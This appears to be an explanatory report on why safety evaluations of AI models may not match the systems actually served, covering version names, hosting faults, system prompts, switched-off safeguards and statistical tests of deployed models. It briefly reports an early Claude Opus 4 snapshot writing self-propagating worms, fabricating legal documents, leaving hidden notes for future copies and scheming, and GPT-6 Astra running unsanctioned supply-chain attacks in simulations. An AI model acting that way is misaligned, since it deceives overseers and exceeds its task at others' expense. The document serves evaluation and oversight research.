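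OpenAI listed several differences between the preview and the released model. The released model could process images, had further training for chat and product use, and had less computing available for each answer. The preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, whereas OpenAI hadn't trained the released model on the puzzles directly. Any of these differences might explain part of the drop, but two scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributed. The change in computing violates the configuration premise, and the change in training violates the identity premise.

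The GPT-4 model released in 2023 was stronger than the versions ARC had tested, whereas the released o3 was weaker than the tested version, at least on these puzzles. A government that used o3's December score to judge the danger of the April release would have been too cautious, which is safer than not being cautious enough. The error would have been worse for a company that bought access because of that score, since it would have received a weaker model than it expected.

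Meta caused a similar mismatch in April 2025 with its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. It advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote for whichever of two chatbots' answers they prefer. The score put Maverick above GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). Testers then noticed that the version on LMArena wasn't the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement did attribute the score to "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*), but readers could easily miss this.

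LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version of Llama 4 consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. LMArena then added the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

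The rank may exaggerate the gap. The Decoder points out that score differences between models were often marginal, and that some older models ranked above widely used versions of Claude. The episode also shows that whether a result carries over depends strongly on the property tested. Training a model to write in a style that voters like can change its LMArena score a great deal while barely changing its knowledge of chemistry.

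Apollo Research's safety tests of Claude Opus 4 used an early snapshot that differed from the model released in May 2025. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that Apollo saw the snapshot attempt to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo found that it schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version publicly or inside the company. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe through such behavior.

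Anthropic published this advice in its safety report and explained why it thought the released model was different. According to the passages quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, when Apollo tested the snapshot, Anthropic hadn't yet fixed its severe tendency to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt. Anthropic believed this fault explained Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely".

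The explanation is plausible, because an evaluator who puts instructions in the system prompt will get alarming results from a model that obeys all of them. If it is right, the same scenarios should produce much less deception in the final model, and running them again would test this. Apollo's result and Anthropic's fix don't establish whether customers received a deceptive model. The fix may not have been enough, since Anthropic accepted that obedience to the system prompt was only part of the cause.

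### Identical weights on different servers

Two customers can get different behaviour from the same weights. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It aims for equal quality on all of them, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how it fell short in August and September of that year.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. From 5 August, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the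 same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

Another fault, on servers using Google's chips, occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word. The fault affected Anthropic's API but not Amazon's or Google's platforms.

The remaining fault was in the step where the software picks the next word. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates, and for some combinations of model and workload this method returned completely wrong results. An earlier patch had hidden the problem, but engineers removed the patch in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault then came and went depending on which calculations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the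 same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't pick up the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An average score is also a poor way to find a fault like the misrouting. Suppose that every misrouted answer scored 20 points lower. The overall score would fall by 0.16 points if 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 3.2 points at the worst hour's rate of 16%. On a test with 300 questions and a true score of 80%, chance alone moves the result by about 2.3 points in a typical run, so a single run couldn't reliably detect even the larger drop.

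Users found the problem first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from ordinary grumbling until they grew more frequent late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since said it will continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve customers. It also said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

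An outside evaluator who tested Claude through Amazon that August would have seen very little of this. The postmortem covers the faults' effect on answer quality but doesn't report whether they changed refusals or other safety behaviour.

How a model is hosted has affected at least one finding relevant to safety. People can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning only if they can follow it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported that R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into its reasoning. DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, so many companies host it. Jose sent requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to these companies, and one called Targon answered them.

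For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code using a different host, Novita. The experiment used 100 difficult science questions with the answer options removed and three attempts at each. GPT-4o scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read.

| | R1 hosted by Targon | R1 hosted by Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
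| Reasoning with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both hosts apparently used an 8-bit copy of the model, so the stated precision doesn't explain the difference. Novita's copy also gave better answers, so Targon's set-up is more likely to have been the faulty one. Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the R1 results and that some of the paper's conclusions lacked good evidence. He still thinks illegible reasoning may help a model reach an answer. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own API, so nobody can compare either host with the developer's version.

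Here the error made the model look harder to monitor than it was. A faulty host could just as easily hide a problem, for example by impairing a model so much that it fails at a deception a correctly served copy would carry out.

A host's price doesn't reliably indicate the quality of the model it serves. *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider*, a 2026 blog post, found that the most expensive host of one Llama model used an 8-bit copy, while a cheaper host kept the original 16-bit precision. The post relies heavily on research by an AI model, and a critic disputed its broader statistics, but its warning about comparisons is sound. If a researcher tests the unmodified model on Monday and a modified one on Tuesday, and OpenRouter switches hosts in between, the modification may seem to have caused an improvement that came from the change of host. A larger sample doesn't remove this error, because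 it may affect every request on Tuesday.

Proprietary models can vary between platforms too. In the discussion below the post, one commenter reported that Claude answered one prompt correctly every time on Amazon Bedrock but only about 70% of the time on Anthropic's own API. This is anecdotal evidence from a single prompt, and the commenter didn't think the difference mattered much. But Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the choice of API provider among the settings that can affect a score, so an evaluator should at least record it.

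### Prompts, routing and reasoning budgets

Many products add their own instructions and settings to the requests they send to the developer's API, and a faulty change to these additions doesn't affect the API itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in March and April 2026. An evaluator who tested the API during those weeks could have reached accurate conclusions about it that didn't hold for Claude Code.

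On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model's reasoning sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic told users about the change and let them raise the setting again, but most kept the default. After users complained that the tool felt less intelligent, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, the program began deleting Claude's old reasoning when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. It should have done this once, but a bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It only appeared in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions that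 engineers ran.

In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt for Claude to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final replies to 100 unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after adding it.

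A person would probably have considered that instruction stylistic, yet it affected the quality of the code, so it is risky to rely on intuition to decide which prompt changes are too small to test. A system prompt can also change safety results in either direction. An instruction to decline medical questions adds refusals, while an instruction to be as helpful as possible to security professionals may remove some.

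Retrieval and tools more often make the served system riskier than the test result indicates. Besides adding abilities, as the chemistry tools did for GPT-4, they expose the model to prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document for the model to follow. A test that gives the model no documents to read doesn't measure how well it resists such instructions.

With routing, the product is a mixture of models. If a share *q* of requests goes to a second model, the overall failure rate is

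(1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

where *a* and *b* are the two models' failure rates on the requests they receive. Suppose the main model fails on 0.1% of requests, and 5% of traffic goes to a cheaper fallback that fails on 2%. The product then fails on about 0.195%, nearly twice the rate that a test of the main model would suggest. An attacker who learns which requests reach the weaker model can do much better than this average by sending only those. A developer can also use routing for safety, by sending suspicious requests to a more cautious model, in which case a test of the main model alone would overstate the risk.

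Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers they studied disclosed in API responses which route a request had taken. An outside evaluator may therefore be combining results from different routes without knowing it.

Changing a model's reasoning budget can affect its results as much as switching to a new model, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness showed. Evaluators should test the highest setting that any customer can buy if they want to know the most a model can do, and the default if they want to know how reliable the product is for a typical user.

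### Removing safeguards for a test

Some mismatches are part of the test's design. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes several layers of protection for the company's models: trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later analysis to find and disrupt abuse.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with the classifiers switched off, as it had with earlier models. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

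Customers use Astra with the classifiers in place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that OpenAI monitors all tool use in its public deployment of Astra for misaligned behaviour. So 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often the product would complete such an attack. The rate in the same scenarios would be about 1.5% if the added protections stopped 95% of the attempts, and 14.6% if they stopped half. UK AISI's result doesn't show which figure is closer, and finding out would require a separate test of the protections.

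A result obtained with the classifiers switched off is still evidence about the product, and probably stronger evidence than a result from a helpful-only model, because switching off a classifier doesn't change the weights. The model behaves as it would in the product up to the point where a classifier would have blocked it. The test doesn't show what the model would do after a block, when it might stop or try another way to reach the same goal.

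OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so two customers can send the same model the same prompt and get different answers. This complicates outside testing of safeguards, because a tester who sends hundreds of suspicious requests from an ordinary account might well be flagged. The tester would then be testing the stricter behavior and could overstate how well the product resists a new user's first attempt.

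Anthropic uses two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for one model under two sets of safeguards. This is the reverse of o3, where one name covered two models. A measurement of the model's underlying ability should apply to both products if they have the same tools and reasoning budget. Evaluators need to test each product's resistance to misuse separately, because the safeguards differ.

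### Probing the deployed system

All these mismatches became known because a developer disclosed them, or because users or researchers noticed something odd. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines public documentation from seven developers and six hosting companies to determine whether an outsider can connect a published safety evaluation to the system now in use. None of the 13 provided all three things needed for a complete connection: a named version of the tested model, a version number that users can see when they call the API, and a clear account of which changes lead to new tests or narrow the earlier claims.

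The paper also reports four small experiments on deployed systems. The first looks at safety behaviour other than refusal, where the system replies but steers the user away from the harmful request. An evaluator who counts only refusals would record this as compliance and understate the safeguards. The second compares DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints (the addresses where programs send their requests) and finds that its behaviour varies between them. The third finds that behaviour differs between languages within a single deployment. The fourth looks for changes over time by repeating fixed probes for 30 days, with settings meant to remove random variation.

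These experiments support a narrower claim than the title makes. They show that behaviour varies, but not that any provider served a different model from the one it had evaluated. The language result doesn't require a mismatch, because an unchanged model can easily be more cautious in English than in another language. An English-only safety test would then describe only English-speaking users' experience, so the measurement premise would fail. That premise also fails for redirection, because the scoring method is at fault.

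The comparison of endpoints and the 30-day experiment give more direct evidence about which model is served and how it is configured, but they can't establish why answers differ. A host of DeepSeek V3 might use lower precision, a different system prompt, an extra filter or faulty software, and each could change an answer in the same way. Similarly, an answer that changes on the twelfth day might reflect new weights, an edited prompt or a different server. Setting the temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness, but other variation can remain. Anthropic's word-selection fault, for example, depended on details of the workload that no user could see or control.

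The paper acknowledges this limit and attributes it to the missing documentation. Without a public record of which version the provider tested and which it serves, an outsider who sees a change has no baseline to compare it with. DeepSeek V3 is easier to check because its weights are public, so a researcher with enough hardware can run a reference copy and compare each host's version with it. For a closed model, only the developer can supply that reference.

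## Version records and rules for retesting

For a closed model, the simplest way to connect a test to the product is a public record of versions. The evaluation report lists the name of the version that evaluators tested, and the API returns the name of the version that answers each request. If the two names match, a reader has some reason to believe that the tested and deployed models are the same, though the strength of that reason depends on the kind of name.

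### Names, aliases, snapshots and hashes

| Kind of name | Example | What it identifies | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family name | GPT-5 | A product line with several versions | Nobody, because it doesn't pick out one version |
| Alias | deepseek-chat | Whichever version the developer currently points it to | The developer; outsiders rely on its documentation |
| Snapshot identifier | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | One version that the developer promises not to change | The developer |
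| Content hash | A string computed from the model's files | One exact set of files | Anyone who has the files |

Aliases and snapshots are hard to tell apart by name. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation, and that people often mistake the new identifiers for aliases.

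The model behind an alias can change in the middle of a test. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically pointed its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of releasing it, and it advised customers to use specific versions in finished products. An evaluator who ran a two-week test through an alias could have combined results from two models in one score.

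DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall traced it through ten documented releases over nineteen months, so a safety result published under that name in 2024 might not hold for the model it pointed to in late 2025. DeepSeek recorded the changes in its release notes, so a careful reader could work out which version was current on a given day.

A content hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The hosting company Replicate gives each deployment a content hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company they studied. They argue that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is identical, bit for bit. That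 seems right for someone who can obtain the files and compute the hash again. A customer who only sends requests still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. (Signed statements from the hardware could reduce that trust.)

### What an accurate identifier leaves out

A model identifier can be accurate without describing the whole system. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for each model ID but can change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks the next word). It acknowledges that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Suppose an evaluator finds that a product blocks 95% of requests for malicious code, and the developer then loosens a classifier so that the product blocks 80%. The API would return the same model ID before and after, because the weights haven't changed.

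Anthropic's *All models* (2025) described models with the same snapshot date as identical on every platform. The weights could have been identical even while the server faults of August and September 2025 gave some customers of Anthropic's own API worse answers than Amazon's customers got. Platforms can also differ deliberately. Microsoft's Azure service turns on content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 snapshot can refuse more requests on Azure than on OpenAI's API.

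Hidden instructions are even harder to identify. *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to a model with the same name. About one refusal in ten on one route cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule, although the experimenter's logged prompt contained no such rule. This never happened on the other route. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer on that route may have supplied it, and the caller can't tell which.

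*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) describes hidden filters in the image generators DALL-E and Gemini that added text to users' prompts to ask for diverse images of people. An evaluator's saved prompts would therefore have differed from what the model received. Harrington and Vermeulen conclude that accurate versioning has to cover filters too, since a product can have many and they can change quickly.

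### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 study is the most detailed check so far of what developers put on record. They examined nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate) to find out whether an outsider could establish a chain of custody, meaning a checkable link from a published evaluation to the version now in use.

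Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard has 29 questions about developers' version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Yes-or-no questions are worth one point, questions with a numerical answer (such as how many days' notice customers get) up to three, and list questions one point per item, for a maximum of 37. One person did the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and saved the source, date and relevant passage for each score. Where every developer scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

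The average was 16.4 points. OpenAI had the most with 23 and Meta the fewest with 8, though Cohere's percentage score was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions didn't apply to Cohere. The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

| What the developer does | Developers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its API model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
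| Documents new safety evaluations for major releases | 6 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can choose | 5 of 9 |
| Lists behaviour changes to existing models in its changelog | 3 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the tested snapshot by an identifier that outsiders can call | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider verify that an API response came from the evaluated version | 0 of 9 |
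| Ties its content policy to particular model versions | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |

(The paper's text gives four for behaviour changes in changelogs, but the recorded score is three.)

Developers publish many safety results and version names but rarely state which version produced which results. OpenAI documented GPT-5 thoroughly, yet its documentation has this gap. The system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, gives detailed scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while customers call dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor who calls the API can't tell whether those scores apply to the model that responds.

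Anthropic is the partial exception. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that Anthropic ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the model's identifier refers to one fixed version. But for some dangerous capabilities, the card reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. That score is a sensible estimate of the worst case, since a maximum is unlikely to understate the risk, but it doesn't measure the version that customers call.

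The zero for verification depends on a strict standard. Abraham and Bucknall require proof that the served weights, system prompt and classifiers match the evaluated ones, and an identifier returned by the developer's own API can't prove that. If a credible statement from the developer were enough, Anthropic would arguably pass for the results it obtained on the final snapshot. I don't think that difference is trivial, because most product documentation in other industries also relies on the maker's statement, and a maker risks consequences for a false statement that it wouldn't risk by saying nothing.

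The hosting services were assessed on four separate criteria and scored more evenly. Six met three of the criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it serves each model, which suggests that the others could too. Hosts also set their own dates for retiring models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September. For those 143 days, evaluators could not repeat a test on Anthropic's own service, although Bedrock customers still had access to the model.

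One person scored the companies, and some results might change with a second rater. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, which may have lowered Meta's score. The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a low score isn't evidence that a company secretly changed anything.

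### Terms that restrict benchmarking

Outsiders could fill some of these gaps by running their own tests, but the terms of service may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses against using the service to compete, which a company could plausibly apply to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

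The "six of nine" figure therefore includes one outright ban and five clauses whose reach is uncertain. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't establish how Anthropic would treat a university. A closer precedent comes from Harrington and Vermeulen, who report that Midjourney closed, without refunds, several paid accounts of researchers testing whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material.

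Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in research, auditing and governance. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer. The safe harbour would protect them when they run tests, but they would still need a way to find out which version they had tested.

### When a change calls for a new test

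A good version record shows that something has changed since the test. Someone then has to decide whether the old result still holds (the persistence premise). It is sensible to retest a property when a change could plausibly affect it. For example, a new filter for malicious code is no reason to repeat a test of the bare model's knowledge of biology.

People are bad at predicting what a change will affect. Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude Code's replies short looked harmless but lowered the quality of its code. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues from theory and experiments that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. This doesn't mean that most updates do damage.

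Updating a model can break a safety filter even if the filter itself hasn't changed. Some safety classifiers take as input a model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues altered these numbers slightly, by the equivalent of a one-degree rotation. The classifiers' ROC-AUC, the chance of ranking a random harmful text above a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, no better than random guessing. Average confidence fell by only 14%, so a developer who monitored confidence could easily miss the failure. The alterations were artificial, and real updates may shift embeddings differently. Still, a developer who retrains a model should retest any filter that depends on its embeddings.

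Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague rules about "material" changes. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to follow to show they comply with the AI Act, already has its own rules.

| Rule | What sets it off | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger (proposed) | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeats the full evaluation |
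| Drift trigger (proposed) | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold | Updates the documentation |
| Component trigger (proposed) | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Logs and discloses the change within a set time |
| EU lighter check | Points that the developer defines in advance, for example by time or training compute | Runs a quicker evaluation, such as an automated one |
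| EU full assessment | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk no longer holds | Reassesses the risks and updates its report to the EU's AI Office |
| EU six-monthly update | Six months pass, for a developer's most capable models | Sends an updated report, with some exceptions |

The two rules differ most clearly when a developer loosens a filter six weeks after release. Under the component trigger, the developer has to disclose the change whatever its effect, and a full evaluation follows if refusals on a fixed set of harmful requests change significantly. Under the Code of Practice, the developer has to finish a new assessment before a deliberate change reaches the market, but only if the change materially undermines the earlier case for acceptable risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it does. A developer who believes the old filter was overcautious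 could conclude in good faith that no assessment is due, and the public might never learn of the change.

The Code also covers changes outside the model's weights, and gives new tools, more computing power per answer and new integrations as examples of changes that can require an update. The capability trigger is partly circular, because a developer can't know that a score has changed without running a test. The Code has a practical advantage here because its lighter checks supply that first test. The best arrangement is probably to disclose every component change, run a quick check, and repeat the full evaluation if the check finds a problem.

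Under the Code, a developer can skip the six-monthly update and the public summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that this status can exempt a model from external evaluation and depends partly on comparable benchmark results. Relying on benchmark results makes sense for capability claims but is weaker for claims about honesty or safeguards, since two models with equal scores can differ in both.

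Developers' own rules are mostly tied to model releases. Six of the nine developers in the scorecard document new safety evaluations for major releases, and Anthropic issues a new model ID for new weights but not for a new classifier. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy based on the EU Code, has developers review their framework at least once a year or after "material changes", but leaves them to decide which changes are material. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks and a separate Frontier Governance Framework for regulatory duties such as risk assessment and model reporting.

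These rules all assume that the developer decides when the model changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers models that keep learning while they serve users. Such a coding assistant might differ from its tested version within a day, with no new release to trigger a retest. A developer could save a copy at regular intervals and test it, but users would already be using a slightly different model.

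### Whether retesting is affordable

Evaluators could not repeat a full external evaluation after every change. Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026, about three weeks apart, so a 20-business-day test started at either of the first two would still have been running at the next. Industry lobbyists made a related complaint that the fixed six-monthly reports in a draft of the EU Code would divert safety engineers to redundant paperwork.

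This objection is strong against full retests but weak against short checks. In *SURE*, Han, Jung and Lee propose running the old and new versions on the same frozen set of safety prompts, then releasing the update, blocking it or escalating the decision. Comparing the results prompt by prompt matters because an attacker needs only one failure, and a better total score can hide new ones, as with a quantised copy's exam score.

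Pairing also makes a small suite more sensitive. Suppose an update introduces 12 failures and fixes three. If new failures and fixes were equally likely, a split at least that bad would occur less than 2% of the time. But a frozen suite can detect only the failures it contains prompts for, and developers may gradually tune their models to it. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret.

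Sampling is another way to save money. A developer can replay a random sample of recent conversations through the changed system, as OpenAI does with new models. This works well for finding common faults. Outside evaluators can also pick a random tenth of all changes for a full test. If a developer makes 20 harmful changes, the evaluators have an 88% chance of testing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it makes only one, the chance is 10%, so random selection is better for detecting repeated carelessness than for preventing a single disaster.

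Safety margins reduce the need for retesting. Suppose a developer considers a score of 50% on a set of cyberattack tasks dangerous, but adds safeguards once a model reaches 40%. A model that scored 30% can then improve by a few points without needing those safeguards. However, each update has to be compared with the last fully tested version, because five updates that each add three points would all look minor next to the version before them but together would take the model to 45%.

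### An illustrative record

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that assessments of frontier models increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. The record below adds version details and an end date. It is an illustration with invented entries, not an existing standard.

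| Field | Example entry | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Ordinary users can't get a working phishing kit from the product | Evaluator |
| Model identifier | example-3-2026-06-01, as returned by the API | Evaluator |
| Weights | Hash of the weight files | Developer |
| Relation to the product | Same weights as customers received at launch | Developer |
| System prompt | Version 14; hash published, text withheld | Developer |
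| Filters | Input classifier 5.2 and output classifier 5.0, both on | Developer |
| Tools and harness | Web search on; harness code published | Evaluator |
| Settings and budget | High reasoning effort; two million tokens per attempt | Evaluator |
| Dates and access | 8 June to 3 July 2026; text only, no raw reasoning | Evaluator |
| Elicitation | Three specialists for 40 hours each, plus automated prompts | Evaluator |
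| Result and checks | No working kit in 600 attempts; a second person read 100 transcripts | Evaluator |
| End of validity | New weights, prompt, filters or tools, or 1 January 2027 | Both |

The hash lets a developer keep the system prompt confidential while ensuring that it can't swap the prompt later without detection. In a dispute, the developer can show the prompt to a regulator, who computes its hash and compares it with the published one. The developer should add random characters to the prompt before hashing, because otherwise anyone who guesses the prompt can confirm the guess.

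The fields a version record needs depend on the claim being tested. For a test of what the bare model can do, the filter entry can be "off", and later filter changes don't invalidate the result. For the phishing claim, the filters are the most important entry, and customers can use that entry only if the API also returns the current filter and prompt versions with each answer. Even then, the developer's statement is the only evidence for four of the entries.

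## Checking from outside which model an API serves

Outsiders can compare answers to check whether customers get the tested model, even when the only other evidence is the developer's own statement. An auditor sends the same prompts to the public endpoint and to a source that runs the right model, called the reference, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from one system. The auditor has no access to the weights in this test and compares distributions of outputs, because a model that picks its words partly at random rarely writes the same long answer twice.

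Most of this research is about companies that resell access to other developers' models, since a reseller can save money by quietly serving a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers, which researchers call shadow APIs. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), about 45.8% of the endpoints failed that paper's identity check, and one endpoint sold as GPT-5 gave answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The same statistics apply when the developer itself is suspected of substituting a model, but a trustworthy reference for comparison is much harder to get.

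### False alarms, power and mixed traffic

The test's null hypothesis is that the reference and the endpoint give every possible answer with the same probability. The auditor measures the difference between the two samples and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. If that would happen less often than a set threshold, such as 5% of the time, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and reports a mismatch.

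That 5% is the false-alarm rate, the share of endpoints serving the advertised model that the test would wrongly flag. Power is the share of real substitutions that it detects. Both figures are needed to judge a test, because it could achieve perfect power by flagging every endpoint or avoid all false alarms by flagging none. If a test has little power, passing it is weak evidence that an endpoint serves the advertised model.

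A provider can make detection harder by substituting another model on only some requests. Let *P* be the distribution of the reference's answers, *R* the substitute's, and *e* the fraction of requests that go to the substitute. Customers then receive answers from the mixture

*Q* = (1 − *e*)*P* + *eR*

An honest endpoint has *e* = 0, and one that always substitutes has *e* = 1. Suppose an auditor can recognise a share *t* of the substitute's answers as foreign, and the genuine model never writes anything like them. The chance of catching at least one in *m* independent queries is

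1 − (1 − *et*)ᵐ

If every substituted answer is recognisable and *e* is 5%, an auditor who sends 59 queries has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one in five is recognisable, the auditor needs 299 queries for the same chance.

In practice, the genuine model also gives some suspicious answers. If 1% of its answers are suspicious, an auditor who sends 299 queries to an honest endpoint has a 95% chance of seeing at least one, so a single suspicious answer doesn't show that the endpoint is dishonest. The auditor has to compare the rate of suspicious answers with the expected 1%. In the example with one recognisable answer in five, the mixed endpoint would give suspicious answers 1.95% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from 1% takes roughly 1,700 queries, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power.

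Zhang and colleagues show that this overlap determines how fast the number of queries grows as *e* shrinks. Halving *e* doubles the number if the substitute often writes things that the genuine model almost never does, and quadruples it if the two models write very similar answers. Among commercial models that their method could separate well, the typical pair needed about 8 queries at *e* = 40% and 64 at *e* = 5%.

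### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. In their experiments, the auditor sends 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue. The auditor collects about ten answers to each from the reference and from the endpoint, cut off at 50 tokens. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates

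discrepancy = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the endpoint) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

Suppose two reference answers to one prompt match at 8 positions on average, two endpoint answers also match at 8, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer at 6. The discrepancy is 8 + 8 − 2 × 6 = 4. To find out whether chance could explain a discrepancy of 4, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recalculate the discrepancy, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 4 or more, the endpoint fails the test.

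The test had a median power of 77.4% against copies that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that marks the text as the provider's). It could also tell a model fine-tuned on a single pass through 1,000 examples of code from the original more than half the time, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. Training a model on one subject therefore changes its answers about others, which makes it hard for a provider to retrain a model unnoticed.

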